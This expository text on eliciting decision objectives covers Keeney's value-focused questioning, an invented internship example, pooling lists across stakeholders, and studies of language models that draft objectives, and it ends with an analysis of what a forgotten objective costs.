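Suppose the devices add two entries to Priya's original six. When she describes the worst internship she can imagine, she mentions writing reports that nobody reads, and when the analyst asks about constraints, she says she won't work weekends. She now has eight entries of very different kinds. For each one, the analyst keeps asking "Why is that important?" until Priya replies that it simply is.

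| Entry | Priya's answers | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| Get a full-time offer | "I'd have a job when I graduate." "I want one I like, that's why I'm doing the degree." | Have a job I like after graduating |
| Work somewhere people have heard of | "Other employers would notice it." | Have a job I like after graduating |
| Learn something new | "It would help me get hired, and I get bored otherwise." | Have a job I like after graduating; enjoy the summer |
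| Earn good money | "I want to pay off some of my loan in September." | Have more money left after the summer |
| Stay near my family | "My father is ill and I help look after him." | Help look after my father |
| Keep weekends free | "That's when I'm at my parents' house." | Help look after my father |
| Avoid wearing a suit | "I'd feel on show all day." "I don't want to dread going to work." | Enjoy the summer |
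| Avoid pointless work | "Ten weeks of that would be miserable." | Enjoy the summer |

Enjoying the summer is not among the eight entries. This objective came up in answer to the question about suits, and again in answer to the one about pointless work.

The questions also changed two objectives Priya already had. "Earn good money" turned out to mean having money left in September, and a high salary in an expensive city may leave her with less than a modest one near home. "Stay near my family" turned out to be about her father, so a job further away with a good train connection might do.

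The analyst then works in the other direction and asks of each end point, "How could that be achieved?" Priya says that to have a job she likes, she would need to impress an employer, meet people in the industry, and find out whether the field suits her. The last two were missing from her own list, and she had earlier recognized them only on the master list. Asked the same question about her father, she suggests working from home on Fridays. That is something to negotiate with an employer, not an objective, so the analyst saves it for the later search for alternatives.

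Asking "What do you mean by that?" helps people identify the parts of an objective. Priya says that enjoying the summer means having interesting colleagues and a project of her own. Keeney distinguishes these parts from means objectives. Interesting colleagues are part of what Priya means by an enjoyable summer, whereas a relaxed dress code only contributes to one.

With the arrows pointing from means to ends, Priya's means-ends network looks like this:

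- work for a well-known company → attract other employers → **have a job I like after graduating**
- learn new skills → get a full-time offer → **have a job I like after graduating**
- meet people in the industry → **have a job I like after graduating**
- find out whether the field suits me → **have a job I like after graduating**
- do useful work → learn new skills
- do useful work → **enjoy the summer**
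- learn new skills → **enjoy the summer**
- dress as I like → **enjoy the summer**
- keep weekends free → **help look after my father**
- live near my family → **help look after my father**
- live near my family → pay less rent → **have more money left after the summer**
- earn a high salary → **have more money left after the summer**

The four objectives in bold are Priya's fundamental objectives for this decision. If she had scored the internships on her eight raw entries and given each entry equal weight, entries about her career would have had at least three eighths of the weight and money one eighth, though she never decided that her career mattered three times as much as money.

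This example is invented, so it can show how the questions work but not how often they succeed.

### Where to stop, and how to tidy up

If the analyst kept asking why, Priya would eventually say that she wants to be happy, as most people would about most things. Happiness in general is too broad to be useful for scoring an internship. Keeney's rule is to stop asking at the basic reasons for caring about this particular decision.

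His work for American Express shows that the stopping point can be debatable. In the mid-1990s, the company had been losing market share for over ten years and wanted to include more than profit in its model for choosing which prospective customers to accept. Market share was a means to long-term profit, among other things, so the usual rule would exclude it from the evaluation. But the model covered only three years, so the executives kept market share as a fundamental objective to represent its effects on later profit, and counted separately only the profit from card use in those three years. This avoids double counting, but the people making the later value judgements need to remember what each objective stands for.

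When many people contribute, the analyst first removes duplicates and groups the rest by topic. Keeney expects to place 50% to 80% of the entries on a first pass. Some entries will not be objectives for this decision. In his example of a country preparing for floods, "collect the relevant data" is about how to do the analysis, and "build heliports" near the danger areas is an alternative.

Many analysts then redraw the network as a value tree, with broad objectives at the top and detailed ones below, which is convenient for scoring. Bergup and colleagues arranged the objectives from their Bochum interviews this way and chose attributes only for the lowest level. But each objective in a tree can have only one parent, so "learn new skills" would have to go under either Priya's career or her summer, and one arrow would disappear.

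Tosunlu, Guillaume and Tsoukiàs (2023) argue in *Conflict Transformation and management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees* that analysts should show what is lost when they convert a map of how a person understands a problem into a value tree. They use two intermediate maps to show what they are simplifying, and applied this method to the Kurdish-Turkish conflict. In severe conflicts, they recommend a separate map for each party, since the parties may not be willing to discuss a shared one.

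### Tests of a good set

Keeney wants a set of fundamental objectives to be complete, concise, measurable and understandable, and to count nothing twice.

Priya can test whether her set of objectives is complete by imagining two internships that do equally well on all four. If she still prefers one, her reason is probably a missing objective. This check needs no master list, but it works only if she can imagine the internships in some detail. It may also miss an objective if the internships she imagines don't differ on it.

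A concise set of objectives takes less effort to score and is harder to distort by accident. In 1988, Martin Weber and colleagues showed that splitting an objective into parts can change the weight people give it, even though its content stays the same. If Priya scores "interesting colleagues" and "a project of my own" separately, she may give enjoyment more weight than if she had scored it once.

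Double counting can be hard to spot. Keeney gives the example of an environmental agency that wants to protect bears in a remote area at low cost. It could measure success by hectares of bear habitat and by the number of bears. If habitat matters only because bears live there, scoring both counts the bears twice. If birds and plants live there too, both objectives can stay, as long as the habitat score reflects only its value to those other species. The analyst can't tell from the wording alone whether two objectives overlap, and has to ask why the person values each one, the same question used to build the network.

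Whether an objective can be measured depends on the attribute used for it. Priya can measure the money she has left in September in dollars, and the help she gives her father in hours a week. For enjoyment, she could talk to former interns and rate each offer from 1 to 5. Getting a job she likes after graduating is the hardest to measure, because she would have to judge how much each internship improves her chances. Keeney and Gregory require an attribute to be operational, since it is no use if nobody can get the information for it.

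An objective is understandable if other people who read it will judge the options in the same way. A careers adviser might take "a job I like" to mean a well-paid one, so Priya should say what she means.

### Trials of starting from objectives

Researchers have tested the idea behind the interview more than the interview itself. In *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999), León had two groups structure the objectives for the same decision, one with each method, and collected 14 independent assessments from each group. According to Selart and Johansen's *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management* (2011), the value-focused group wrote down every kind of objective a solution should meet before suggesting solutions, while the other group suggested solutions first. The group that began with objectives covered more aspects of the problem and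 came up with more solutions, which were also more varied.

This supports Keeney's advice about the order of work, though a comparison this small can reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation. It also doesn't show how much either group left out. León did not compare value-focused thinking with the easier method an analyst would otherwise use, which is to ask for a list and then ask for more.

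Selart and Johansen tested whether seeing objectives improves people's ideas. They recruited 70 human-resources employees of a large organization in Sweden, of whom 65 finished. Everyone had 40 minutes to list as many ways as they could for their workplace to save about £1,500 over the coming year. Everyone also read the same instructions, which promised a reward to whoever listed the most. The value-focused group was additionally shown seven goals from local politicians, including a balanced budget, motivated employees and a better creative climate.

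| | No goals | Seven goals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Ideas per person | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Average rating for innovativeness (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 4.38 |

(The averages in the middle row combine the published figures for two subgroups.)

The group with goals produced about 30% fewer ideas, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The published table gives standard deviations of about 2 ideas, but these fit the reported test only if they are standard errors. In that case, the number of ideas varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 9, and the two groups overlapped a good deal.

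Selart and Johansen suggest that value-focused thinking was new to the employees and took more effort. But nobody taught them a new method; they only read seven extra lines, some of which ruled out easy answers. For example, "Reduce benefits to personnel", a typical idea from the other group, is hard to reconcile with keeping employees motivated.

The higher ratings are also less impressive than they look. The researchers rated the ideas without knowing which group had written them, and an independent rater mostly agreed. But typical ideas from the group with goals were "focus on creativity and enthusiasm" and "expand personnel health programmes". The first more or less repeats the politicians' goals, and the second would presumably cost money, at least at first. A rater could reasonably find these ideas more innovative than charging higher fees, even if they were no better as ways to save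 £1,500.

The study can't show whether value-focused questions help people find their own objectives, because the employees were given ready-made ones. Selart and Johansen acknowledge that León's participants wrote their own, and say they could not do the same for practical reasons.

### Where the interview can go wrong

An analyst who asks "Why is that important?" assumes that people have a reason and can report it. Priya may just dislike suits, but with the analyst waiting for an answer, she may make up a respectable reason, which then enters the network as an objective. This is Slovic's point about constructed preferences. Invented objectives are harder to detect here than with a master list because the analyst can't include decoys as easily. As a precaution, the analyst can ask her a week later how much pay she would give up for a more enjoyable summer. If she says none, the objective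 probably doesn't belong in the set.

The analyst can also lead Priya. Asking "Is it that you want to enjoy the summer?" is quicker than waiting for her to find her own words, and she will probably say yes. Analysts also decide which entries to pursue, when to stop asking why, and which entries mean the same thing. When Keeney worked with the US Department of Homeland Security on comparing hazards such as terrorism and pandemics, 13 officials gave about 350 answers to five written questions. He turned each answer into an objective and sorted the objectives himself. Another analyst might have sorted them differently.

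Little research exists to help analysts make these choices consistently. Franco and Montibeller (2011) observe that researchers have studied how analysts structure such models much less than the axioms behind them. It would help if analysts kept people's own wording for as long as possible, showed them the finished network, and had a colleague structure the same answers independently.

The method is also slow. The Seagate interviews took about 12 hours in total, not counting the time needed to sort the answers. Even an hour with an expert doesn't guarantee a full list, since those executives still named only about a third of the objectives that the group later accepted. A questionnaire like the one for Homeland Security saves time but doesn't allow follow-up questions on each answer.

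Nobody seems to have compared the whole interview with simply asking people again for more objectives. A trial could randomly assign students who are about to choose an internship to one of three groups. After writing their own lists, the first group would get the 2010 warning with a target of six more objectives. The second would have an hour's interview with all of Keeney's questions. The third would spend an hour with an interviewer who may say only "What else?", which would separate the effect of the questions from that of time and attention. All the students would then go through the same master list, and outsiders would match the students' own objectives to it.

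If the share of objectives that students miss has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, which is a guess, the researchers would need 65 students in each group for about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two groups. That means about 130 hours of interviews, which seems reasonable for a method that analysts have recommended for over thirty years. The researchers should also record objectives that are not on the master list and have the students rate them a week later. Otherwise the interviewer would get no credit for finding out what Priya meant about the suit.

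## Lists from other people and from language models

Even an hour of good questions draws on only one person's memory. Other people who face the same decision will probably forget different things, so combining their lists should fill some of the gaps. A language model can give similar help within seconds by drafting a list from what many people have written about similar decisions.

### Pooling

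Pooling takes three steps. Each person lists objectives alone. Someone merges the lists, removes duplicates and puts the entries into the same form. Then each person reads the merged list and checks the objectives that matter to them, including any that only others listed.

Suppose Priya combines her list of objectives for an internship with the lists of two classmates. One classmate wrote "have a project of my own" and the other wrote "work abroad", neither of which was on Priya's list. She checks the project and leaves "work abroad" unchecked because of her father. The merged list works as a small master list for her, and reading an objective she doesn't share does her no harm.

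Priya can ignore anything on the merged list that she doesn't want, but an objective may belong in a company's set even if only one manager thought of it. A company can therefore use the last step to find out which objectives the group shares and which belong to one person or department.

### Twelve executives and 39 objectives

Pooling people's lists can add many objectives that each person missed. Keeney interviewed executives at Seagate Software for an hour each and combined their answers into 39 specific objectives in eight categories, such as creating the best software organization, contributing to customer value and helping employees achieve satisfaction. According to Bond and colleagues, individual executives had named between 8 and 23 of these objectives, with an average of 14.2 (36%), and only one had named more than half. No objective was on everybody's list. The two most common,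 building integrated software and sustaining growth, came from nine executives each.

The executives did better on whole topics, naming something in 5.2 of the eight categories on average, or 65%. The 36% therefore depends on how finely Keeney divided the answers when he merged them. The same effect appeared in the Swiss wastewater decisions.

Bond and colleagues write that the executives listed only 36% of the objectives they later recognized as relevant, but their data can't establish this, because the executives accepted the merged list only as a group. If every executive had marked all 39 objectives as relevant, the average share missed would be 64%. If they had marked only half, as the 2008 students typically did, and had included everything they named themselves, it would be about 27%. The case is still good evidence that one executive's list is a poor substitute for the group's.

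### How many people to ask

Would fewer than 12 interviews have been enough? The 2008 paper shows how many executives named each objective, which is all we need to work this out:

| Executives who named the objective | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objectives | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose Keeney had interviewed only *m* of the 12, chosen at random. If *k* of the 12 would have named a given objective, then:

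chance of missing it = C(12 − k, m) / C(12, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* people from *n*. For an objective that five executives named, three interviews would miss it with probability 35/220, or 16%. Adding up the chances for all 39 objectives gives the expected coverage. (These figures are arithmetic from the published counts. Bond and colleagues don't report them.)

| Executives interviewed | Objectives found on average | Share of the 39 |
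|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 36% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 58% |
| 3 | 28.0 | 72% |
| 4 | 31.4 | 80% |
| 6 | 35.2 | 90% |
| 9 | 37.9 | 97% |
| 12 | 39 | 100% |

The second interview adds more than eight objectives on average, while the last six together add fewer than four. An analyst with little time should therefore talk to three or four people rather than one, and can reasonably stop at six.

The 100% in the last row is true by construction, because the 39 objectives are everything the 12 executives said. Only three objectives were each named by just one executive: helping customers pursue their core business, recognizing employees' achievements, and being a good corporate citizen. Averaged over all possible interview orders, the last executive therefore adds 3/12, or a quarter, of an objective, and a thirteenth would probably have added slightly less. So the pool was close to everything that executives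 like these would say in such an interview.

These three objectives are also the easiest to lose. Six interviews would miss each of them half the time. Dropping every objective with a single mention from the merged list would delete all three, and dropping those with fewer than three mentions would remove ten of the 39. Cutting the list this way would be a mistake, because the number of people who name an objective depends on how easily it comes to mind as well as how much it matters. The students' missed objectives were nearly as important as their listed ones, but nobody rated the Seagate objectives, so we can't say whether the rare ones mattered less.

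The curve probably overstates somewhat how well pooling works, because people writing on a blank page will each name fewer objectives than these executives did in an interview. The executives were also all in top management, including the chairman, the head of the new software business and several former owners of companies Seagate had bought. One of the eight categories concerned employees' satisfaction, but no ordinary employees took part. Only one executive thought of recognizing achievement, which many programmers might well have listed.

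Haag and colleagues studied how many stakeholders an analyst needs, and which ones, in the five Swiss wastewater decisions. Their online survey tested category names, a master list, and a task in which participants took another perspective. Neither the category names nor the perspective-taking task made a substantial difference. Perspective-taking is the closest a person working alone can come to pooling objectives with others, but imagining what other people would want seems to be a poor substitute for reading what they do want, or at least for reading a prepared list.

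With the survey's help, the participants in each decision produced between 30 and 38 distinct objectives, and five to nine people were enough to produce all of them. This looks much like the Seagate curve, in which five executives cover 86% and nine cover 97%. With a master list, an average participant had 12 objectives, which is also about a third of the pool.

However, the agreement is partly due to the master list. People who choose from the same list will soon have chosen everything on it that anyone wants, so the pool stops growing early. Brainstorming alone yields 3.3 objectives per person, so five participants would have at most 17 between them, and nine at most 30, even if no two people wrote the same thing. Five to nine people is therefore a good rule for a survey that includes a master list, but probably too few for a pool of unaided lists. An analyst also can't know in advance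 who holds the rare objectives, so the best precaution is to choose people whom the decision will affect in different ways.

Haag and colleagues recommend combining brainstorming with a master list, which needs no facilitator, and consider an online survey promising for large groups. For most public decisions, this seems better than a series of interviews. The drawback is that someone has to write the master list first, and pooling a few stakeholders' unaided lists is a sensible way to do that.

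### Working alone before working together

Finishing one's own list before any discussion matters especially when lists will be pooled, because merging lists only helps if they differ. Keeney (2012), in *Value-Focused Brainstorming*, applies this rule to the search for alternatives. The group first identifies its objectives, so that people look for alternatives that achieve something they value. Each person then creates alternatives alone before any discussion, whereas in ordinary brainstorming people call out ideas together. Keeney argues that early discussion anchors everyone, so the group never hears the full range of ideas its members would have had alone.

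The procedure starts with a precise statement of the problem. HispanicAd's *How to make Brainstorming more Effective*, a trade article that quotes Keeney, gives the example of a division that wants to "communicate more effectively with corporate headquarters". Keeney would have the division specify which communication it wants to improve, with whom, and why. The reason helps identify its objectives. A division that wants its budget approved faster needs different ideas from one that wants headquarters to understand its customers.

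The reasons for working alone apply at least as strongly to listing objectives, where part-list cueing is a further risk. Junior members may also hesitate to add a personal aim after their manager has talked about profit. At Seagate, the executives did not meet as a group to discuss the objectives until all 39 were on paper, which protected those that few people had listed. But the meeting was a poor way to find out whether anyone disagreed with the objectives, which an anonymous checklist sent beforehand would have shown within a day.

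### What a language model drafts

Pooling takes other people's time, and a person making a private decision may not know anyone in the same position. A language model is always available. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) posed as an ordinary buyer who wanted a new electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000, and asked two chatbots for criteria. DeepSeek-V3 suggested 22 criteria in eight groups, from battery range to resale value, and ChatGPT gave a similar list. Bohanec and colleagues call suggesting criteria the most important single contribution of language models to this kind of decision analysis. They say such a list can save days or even weeks of work, but that the user still has to check it.

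Experienced analysts judged the lists, and no real buyer took part. The lists look good, but we don't know whether they contain what a buyer would forget. DeepSeek's list has no entry for crash-test ratings or for the emissions from making the car, while the tree of criteria that ChatGPT built later in the session has both. Neither mentions how the car looks or how quiet it is. Merging drafts from two models is also a form of pooling, but the models learned from much the same text, so they will probably share more gaps than two people would.

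Simon and Siebert (2025) carried out the most careful test so far in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*. They took six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which experienced analysts had developed objectives for an organization or a public policy, and asked a model to produce objectives for the same decisions. They avoided personal decisions because people's preferences differ, so there is no agreed list to compare with the model's. One of the six papers was Keeney's on value-focused brainstorming, which includes objectives for evacuating large buildings.

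The researchers used two prompts for each decision. The simple one asked in a sentence, as a layperson might, for a set of objectives, and required each to begin with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed one added nine properties that Keeney recommends for a set of objectives and explicitly excluded means objectives. Both researchers then scored all 12 sets on the nine properties from 1 to 7. Their separate scores agreed closely (rank correlation 0.93), and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the joint scores.

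Every set of objectives that Simon and Siebert scored came from GPT-4o Mini. They ran some of the prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 only to check that the main results held. The journal publisher's press release, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (INFORMS, 2025), wrongly gives the impression that the study compared those four models with the experts.

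The sets scored well on the properties that mostly concern one objective at a time. The median was 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for each of three others: whether the choice can affect the objective, whether one can measure it, and whether one can get the information to do so. The other five properties, including completeness, avoiding redundancy, and conciseness, had medians between 2 and 3. The table shows what was missing in each case, with the scores for the simple prompt first and the detailed prompt second.

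| Decision | What the model's sets left out | Complete | Nonredundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating large buildings | Property operations, risks to responders, effects on friends and relatives | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |
| Appraising junior soldiers | Motivation, resilience, confidence, self-esteem and work ethic (simple prompt) | 2.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 4 |
| Energy for the US Department of Defense | Little | 6, 5.5 | 2.5, 3 |
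| Planning for cybersecurity | Almost all the actual harm from incidents, apart from one general entry (simple prompt) | 1.5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Automated driving | Speed and comfort | 2, 2 | 2, 3.5 |
| Early-stage drug development | The economic cost to society | 5, 5 | 3.5, 2.5 |

Some of these gaps are striking, since most people who use a car want to arrive quickly and in comfort, and anyone planning an evacuation should think about the firefighters. Simon and Siebert suggest that the energy sets were nearly complete because the original paper had taken its objectives from public documents, which the model may have learned from. If that is right, a model's draft reflects what people have published about a decision, and it will be least complete where the objectives are local, private or too obvious for anyone to write down.

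The sets were redundant mostly because they included means objectives. Eleven of the 12 sets had 20 objectives, with no grouping. For automated driving, the model suggested minimizing response time and minimizing false positives and negatives. Both matter because they prevent accidents, so scoring them alongside a safety objective would count the same benefit twice. The instruction to leave out means objectives had little effect. Across the six decisions, the detailed prompt raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six.

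The completeness scores are less reliable than the agreement between the two researchers suggests. Both knew that a model had written the sets, and both treated the published set as the standard, although analysts can forget objectives too. Simon had also co-written the paper on defence energy, and Siebert the one on drug development. The model scored highest on completeness for these two decisions, at 5 to 6 compared with 1.5 to 3.5 for the others. With only six decisions, this may be a coincidence, and the public documents may explain the high score for defence energy. But someone who has worked on a set of objectives may also recognize them more easily in different words, in which case the model's other sets were more complete than they seemed.

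Simon and Siebert also tried better prompts for two of the decisions. They added Keeney's devices for thinking of objectives, such as the wish list. They also criticized the model's first set, without revealing the answer, and asked for a revision. Using both techniques together shrank each set from 20 objectives to six.

| | Cybersecurity, detailed prompt | Cybersecurity, both techniques | Drug development, detailed prompt | Drug development, both techniques |
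|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |

The prompts made the sets much tidier but hardly more complete. The criticism also has to come from someone who knows decision analysis, so an ordinary user couldn't easily copy this result.

### A list for scoring and a list for reminding

Most of Simon and Siebert's nine properties describe a set that is ready for scoring alternatives. Someone who has forgotten half of their objectives needs reminders first, and a good list of reminders needs different properties. Redundancy hardly matters, because a few overlapping entries take seconds to read and the person can merge them later. Means objectives help too, since they can remind people of the ends they serve. Gaps are more serious, because the list can't remind anyone of an objective it omits. The untidy set of 20 may therefore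 be more useful for this purpose than the polished set of six.

Consistent with this distinction, Keeney told Simon and Siebert that both evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create", but that nobody should use either for a quality decision analysis, because the evaluation should include only fundamental objectives. The published set of evacuation objectives contained three concerns that were missing from both lists, so a group that relied on the model alone would have missed them.

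Shorter lists can also overlap. When Simon and Siebert gave Gemini the simple prompt about defence energy, it returned only six objectives. Three were about energy efficiency, energy consumption and energy waste, which are nearly the same objective, and none of the six mentioned cost or the safety of personnel.

Studies that judged goals one at a time have reached mixed conclusions. Simon and Siebert cite Waterfield and colleagues, who found that experienced teachers saw no significant difference in quality between goals that special-education experts wrote for individual pupils and goals that ChatGPT wrote. They also cite Lieder and colleagues, whose participants in three settings preferred randomly selected goals to ones generated with AI. Neither result is strong evidence about forgotten objectives, because a person may have thought of a well-written goal anyway.

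### Combining the two lists

Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure in four steps:

1. The people making the decision brainstorm their own objectives. Only then do they ask a model for a set, with a full description of the decision and of what makes a good set.
2. They merge the two lists by hand. If an objective is on only one of them, they keep it if it is essential and not redundant.
3. The model improves the wording of each objective, to make it measurable and easy to understand. People then group similar objectives, remove the remaining means objectives and combine any that they can't judge separately.
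4. The group checks that the set as a whole reflects the decision, and returns to an earlier step if it doesn't.

The work is divided this way because the model scored well on single objectives and badly on whole sets. People go first so that the model's list doesn't anchor them. Keeney gives the same reason for having people work alone before a discussion.

The researchers illustrate the procedure with the defence-energy decision. They made up a human list of nine objectives, and the model produced 12. Six objectives were on both lists, and the researchers kept three that were on only one. Reducing energy consumption came from the human list, while protecting supplies from hostile interference and reducing the logistical burden came from the model's. After refinement, six objectives remained, including mission capability, the safety of personnel and net economic impact.

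All six were already on the invented human list in some form. The model mostly contributed better wording, plus the point about hostile interference, which became part of a broader objective about the vulnerability of supplies. Two objectives that only the human list had, creating domestic energy jobs and avoiding political friction, disappeared at the merging step. The example shows how to carry out the procedure, but it doesn't show the model filling a gap, and it couldn't have, because Simon and Siebert made up the human list.

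The merging step is also risky, because whoever decides that an objective is not essential can delete something that one group member cares about a great deal. In the pooling procedure, each person checks the merged list before anyone shortens it, and that check would be easy to add here.

### Newer models and missing tests

GPT-4o Mini was a small model even when Simon and Siebert used it, and developers have since replaced all four models they tried with much more capable ones. The findings are better understood as evidence about one cheap model from an earlier generation, although MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026), a press release from Siebert's institution, presented them in May 2026 as evidence of what AI can and can't do. A current model may well follow the instruction to leave out means objectives, but it may not close the gaps, because some objectives depend on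 facts about the person or the organization that nobody has told it.

*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't settle this. It is about a procedure that derives weights by comparing criteria in pairs. Human annotators named the criteria that mattered for several kinds of decision, and another language model then picked which of several prompting methods had produced the closest match, in 75 cases for each model tested. Dividing the work among several model agents won 38 of the 75 cases with Qwen2.5. Giving one model the whole procedure in a single prompt won only 13 with GPT-4o Mini, the same model that Simon and Siebert had tested. But the judge always had to choose a winner, so a method could win with a list that left out half of what the annotators had named. A count of the missing criteria would have been more informative.

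*CritLens* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work in this field, which has concentrated on building decision models automatically and has implicitly assumed that the results are good enough to use directly. The paper is about helping people discover criteria in reviews. This seems a promising use of language models, because reviews contain the objectives of many people who have already lived with their choice. A hotel guest may write about the noisy lift without having thought to list "sleep well" before booking.

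Other papers have tested related skills. *LAMDA* has models turn a written description of a decision into an influence diagram, which shows how the choices, uncertainties and things of value depend on each other. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for judging what models and people contribute to a decision, with two benchmark cases.

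Nobody seems to have measured how many of a person's forgotten objectives a model would supply. Researchers could easily get a first estimate by asking several current models for 30 objectives for a summer internship and counting how many of the 29 items on the 2008 master list they cover. That list may have been in the models' training data, so a newer list, or a decision that nobody has studied, would be better. A more direct test would be to replace the master list with the model's draft in the usual procedure and count the items people check that they had not listed themselves. A separate use of the model would be to interview the person first.

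Nor has any published study tested whether a model's list narrows what people go on to add. The 2010 experiments offer some reassurance, because students who saw four examples before writing did not clearly write fewer objectives of their own. But a model's list is much longer, fluently written and neatly categorized. A reader may assume it is complete, as some people seem to do with an expert's fault tree, and stop looking for more. Priya might read 20 sensible objectives about pay, skills and contacts, check 12 of them and never mention her father.

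A simple trial could test this. One group of students would write their own lists before seeing the model's, while another would see the model's list first and then add whatever it lacked. Researchers would count the important objectives in each group's final lists that were not on the model's list, since only the students could have supplied those. If people do stop early, the second group should have fewer.

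## What a missing objective costs

Someone who doubles their list, talks to an analyst and reads other people's lists will probably still miss a few objectives. Missing them does no harm if the person would have made the same choice anyway and had no better option to look for. The harm therefore depends on the options and on how hard the person searches among them.

### Two internship offers

Suppose a student has two internship offers and cares about five things, none of which is just a means to another. The last column gives each objective's contribution to offer A's lead in the additive model, calculated as the objective's weight times the difference between the two offers' scores on it.

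| Objective | Weight | Offer A | Offer B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.090 |
| Résumé | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.040 |
| Learning | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.060 |
| Enjoyment | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.075 |
| Location | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | **0.585** | **0.695** | **−0.110** |

With all five objectives, B is better by 0.11. If the student lists only pay and résumé, their weights rise to 0.60 and 0.40, and A scores higher, 0.86 to 0.60. This student has forgotten three of the five objectives, slightly more than the business students typically missed.

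The student loses 0.11 in value by taking A. Suppose the best-paid internship pays $3,000 a month more than the worst-paid one, and scores rise in proportion to pay. That $3,000 range has a weight of 0.30, so the mistake is as bad as a pay cut of $1,100 a month.

Adjusting the weights won't reveal the mistake, because A is better on both listed objectives. A student who lists all five objectives but carelessly weights them equally still gets the right answer, with B ahead by 0.72 to 0.52.

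Forgetting any one of the five objectives leaves B ahead. Forgetting two wrongly puts A ahead in three of the ten possible cases, and so does forgetting three. But few students would forget pay, which has the largest weight. If pay is always on the list, forgetting two of the other four objectives makes A win in half of the cases, and forgetting three does so in three quarters. The risk is higher because A is strong on the objective that is easiest to remember. Employers who want to attract students have a reason to compete on the objectives students remember most easily.

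### When an omission does no harm

Forgetting an objective can't change which option is best if all the options do equally well on it, so Morton advises leaving such objectives out.

An omission is also harmless if the forgotten objectives have little weight compared with the winner's lead. Suppose one option leads by L on the listed objectives, and the missing ones make up a share w of the total weight. In the worst case, the other option is better on all of them by the whole range from 0 to 1. The leader still wins if:

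(1 − w)L > w, or equivalently w < L / (1 + L)

B leads by 0.11 on the full list, so further objectives could overturn the result only if they made up more than about 10% of the total weight. A leads by 0.26 on the short list, which is safe only if the missing objectives make up less than 21% of the total weight, but they make up 50%. If people typically miss half of what matters to them, no lead on an unaided list is safe by this test, because the lead would have to be 1 when w = 0.5.

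The worst case is unlikely, though, and a listed objective can make up for a forgotten one if options that do well on one tend to do well on the other. A student who forgets résumé but lists the other four objectives still chooses correctly, partly because A beats B on both résumé and pay. But a listed objective can lead to a worse choice if it conflicts with the forgotten ones. Employers often pay more for work that is dull or in an unpopular place, so a student who lists only pay may prefer the jobs that are worst on everything else.

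To estimate how much this matters, suppose people list half of what they care about, the forgotten half varies just as much between options, and the totals for both halves follow a bell curve. Let ρ be the correlation between an option's total on the listed objectives and its total on all of them. The chance of choosing the better of two options is then 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the average gain over choosing at random is ρ times what it would be with a complete list.

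| The listed and forgotten halves | Correlation between the halves | Chance of choosing the better of two options | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to go together | 0.5 | 83% | 87% |
| Are unrelated | 0 | 75% | 71% |
| Tend to conflict | −0.5 | 67% | 50% |

So listing half of one's objectives is much better than listing none. These figures come from a simplified model, but they suggest that missing half usually makes a choice somewhat worse and only sometimes disastrous.

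### Evidence on decision quality

There is little direct evidence that people who miss objectives make worse decisions. Bond and colleagues admit that they have none. They consider worse decisions an obvious implication of their findings, given the widespread belief that thinking about one's objectives helps, but that belief is weak evidence.

Bond and colleagues suggest giving people a hypothetical decision and checking whether help with their objectives leads to fewer "normative violations", meaning breaches of the rules of rational choice. This test might not detect the harm from a missing objective. A student who takes offer A for its pay and résumé value breaks no rule, because A is better on everything they listed. A better test would be to have people judge their choice later against a full list of objectives.

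They also expect omissions to mislead anyone who models people's choices. Suppose the student lists only pay and résumé but takes B because it feels right. An analyst who knows only the two listed objectives will see the student choose the offer that is worse on both, and may conclude that the student is irrational or doesn't care about money. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

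The 2008 paper cites Paul Nutt's research on organizations as showing that firms often consider too few criteria and make better decisions when they consider more. In the cited article, *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity* (1998), Nutt examined 317 strategic decisions and how managers had evaluated their options, such as by analysis, bargaining or personal judgement. To find out when each approach succeeds, he measured complexity by the number of criteria, the number of alternatives and the perceived difficulty of the evaluation.

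Even if the firms that considered more criteria did better, that would not show that adding criteria improves a decision, because those firms may also have had more time, more information or better managers. Nobody assigned firms at random to long or short lists, so the comparison is at most weak evidence of how much a missing objective harms a decision.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher knows the right answer. Decision analysts have studied the effect of missing attributes since at least *Influence of missing attributes on selecting a best multiattribute alternative* (Barron, 1987). A later simulation, *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996), left out relevant attributes and assumed that people make errors when they state their preferences. How well the models predicted preferences depended on the procedure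 for eliciting them, so when a list is incomplete, the way an analyst asks about the remaining objectives can make the predictions better or worse. But simulations don't show how often real options differ on the objectives that people forget, which determines how much harm the omission does.

### Options nobody looks for

A missing objective can also keep the student from finding a better option than the two offers, and the evidence for this effect is stronger. In the first of Siebert and Keeney's five studies of important personal decisions, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set was not obvious, and the ones they overlooked were as good on average as the ones they found. In the other four, people created more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts.

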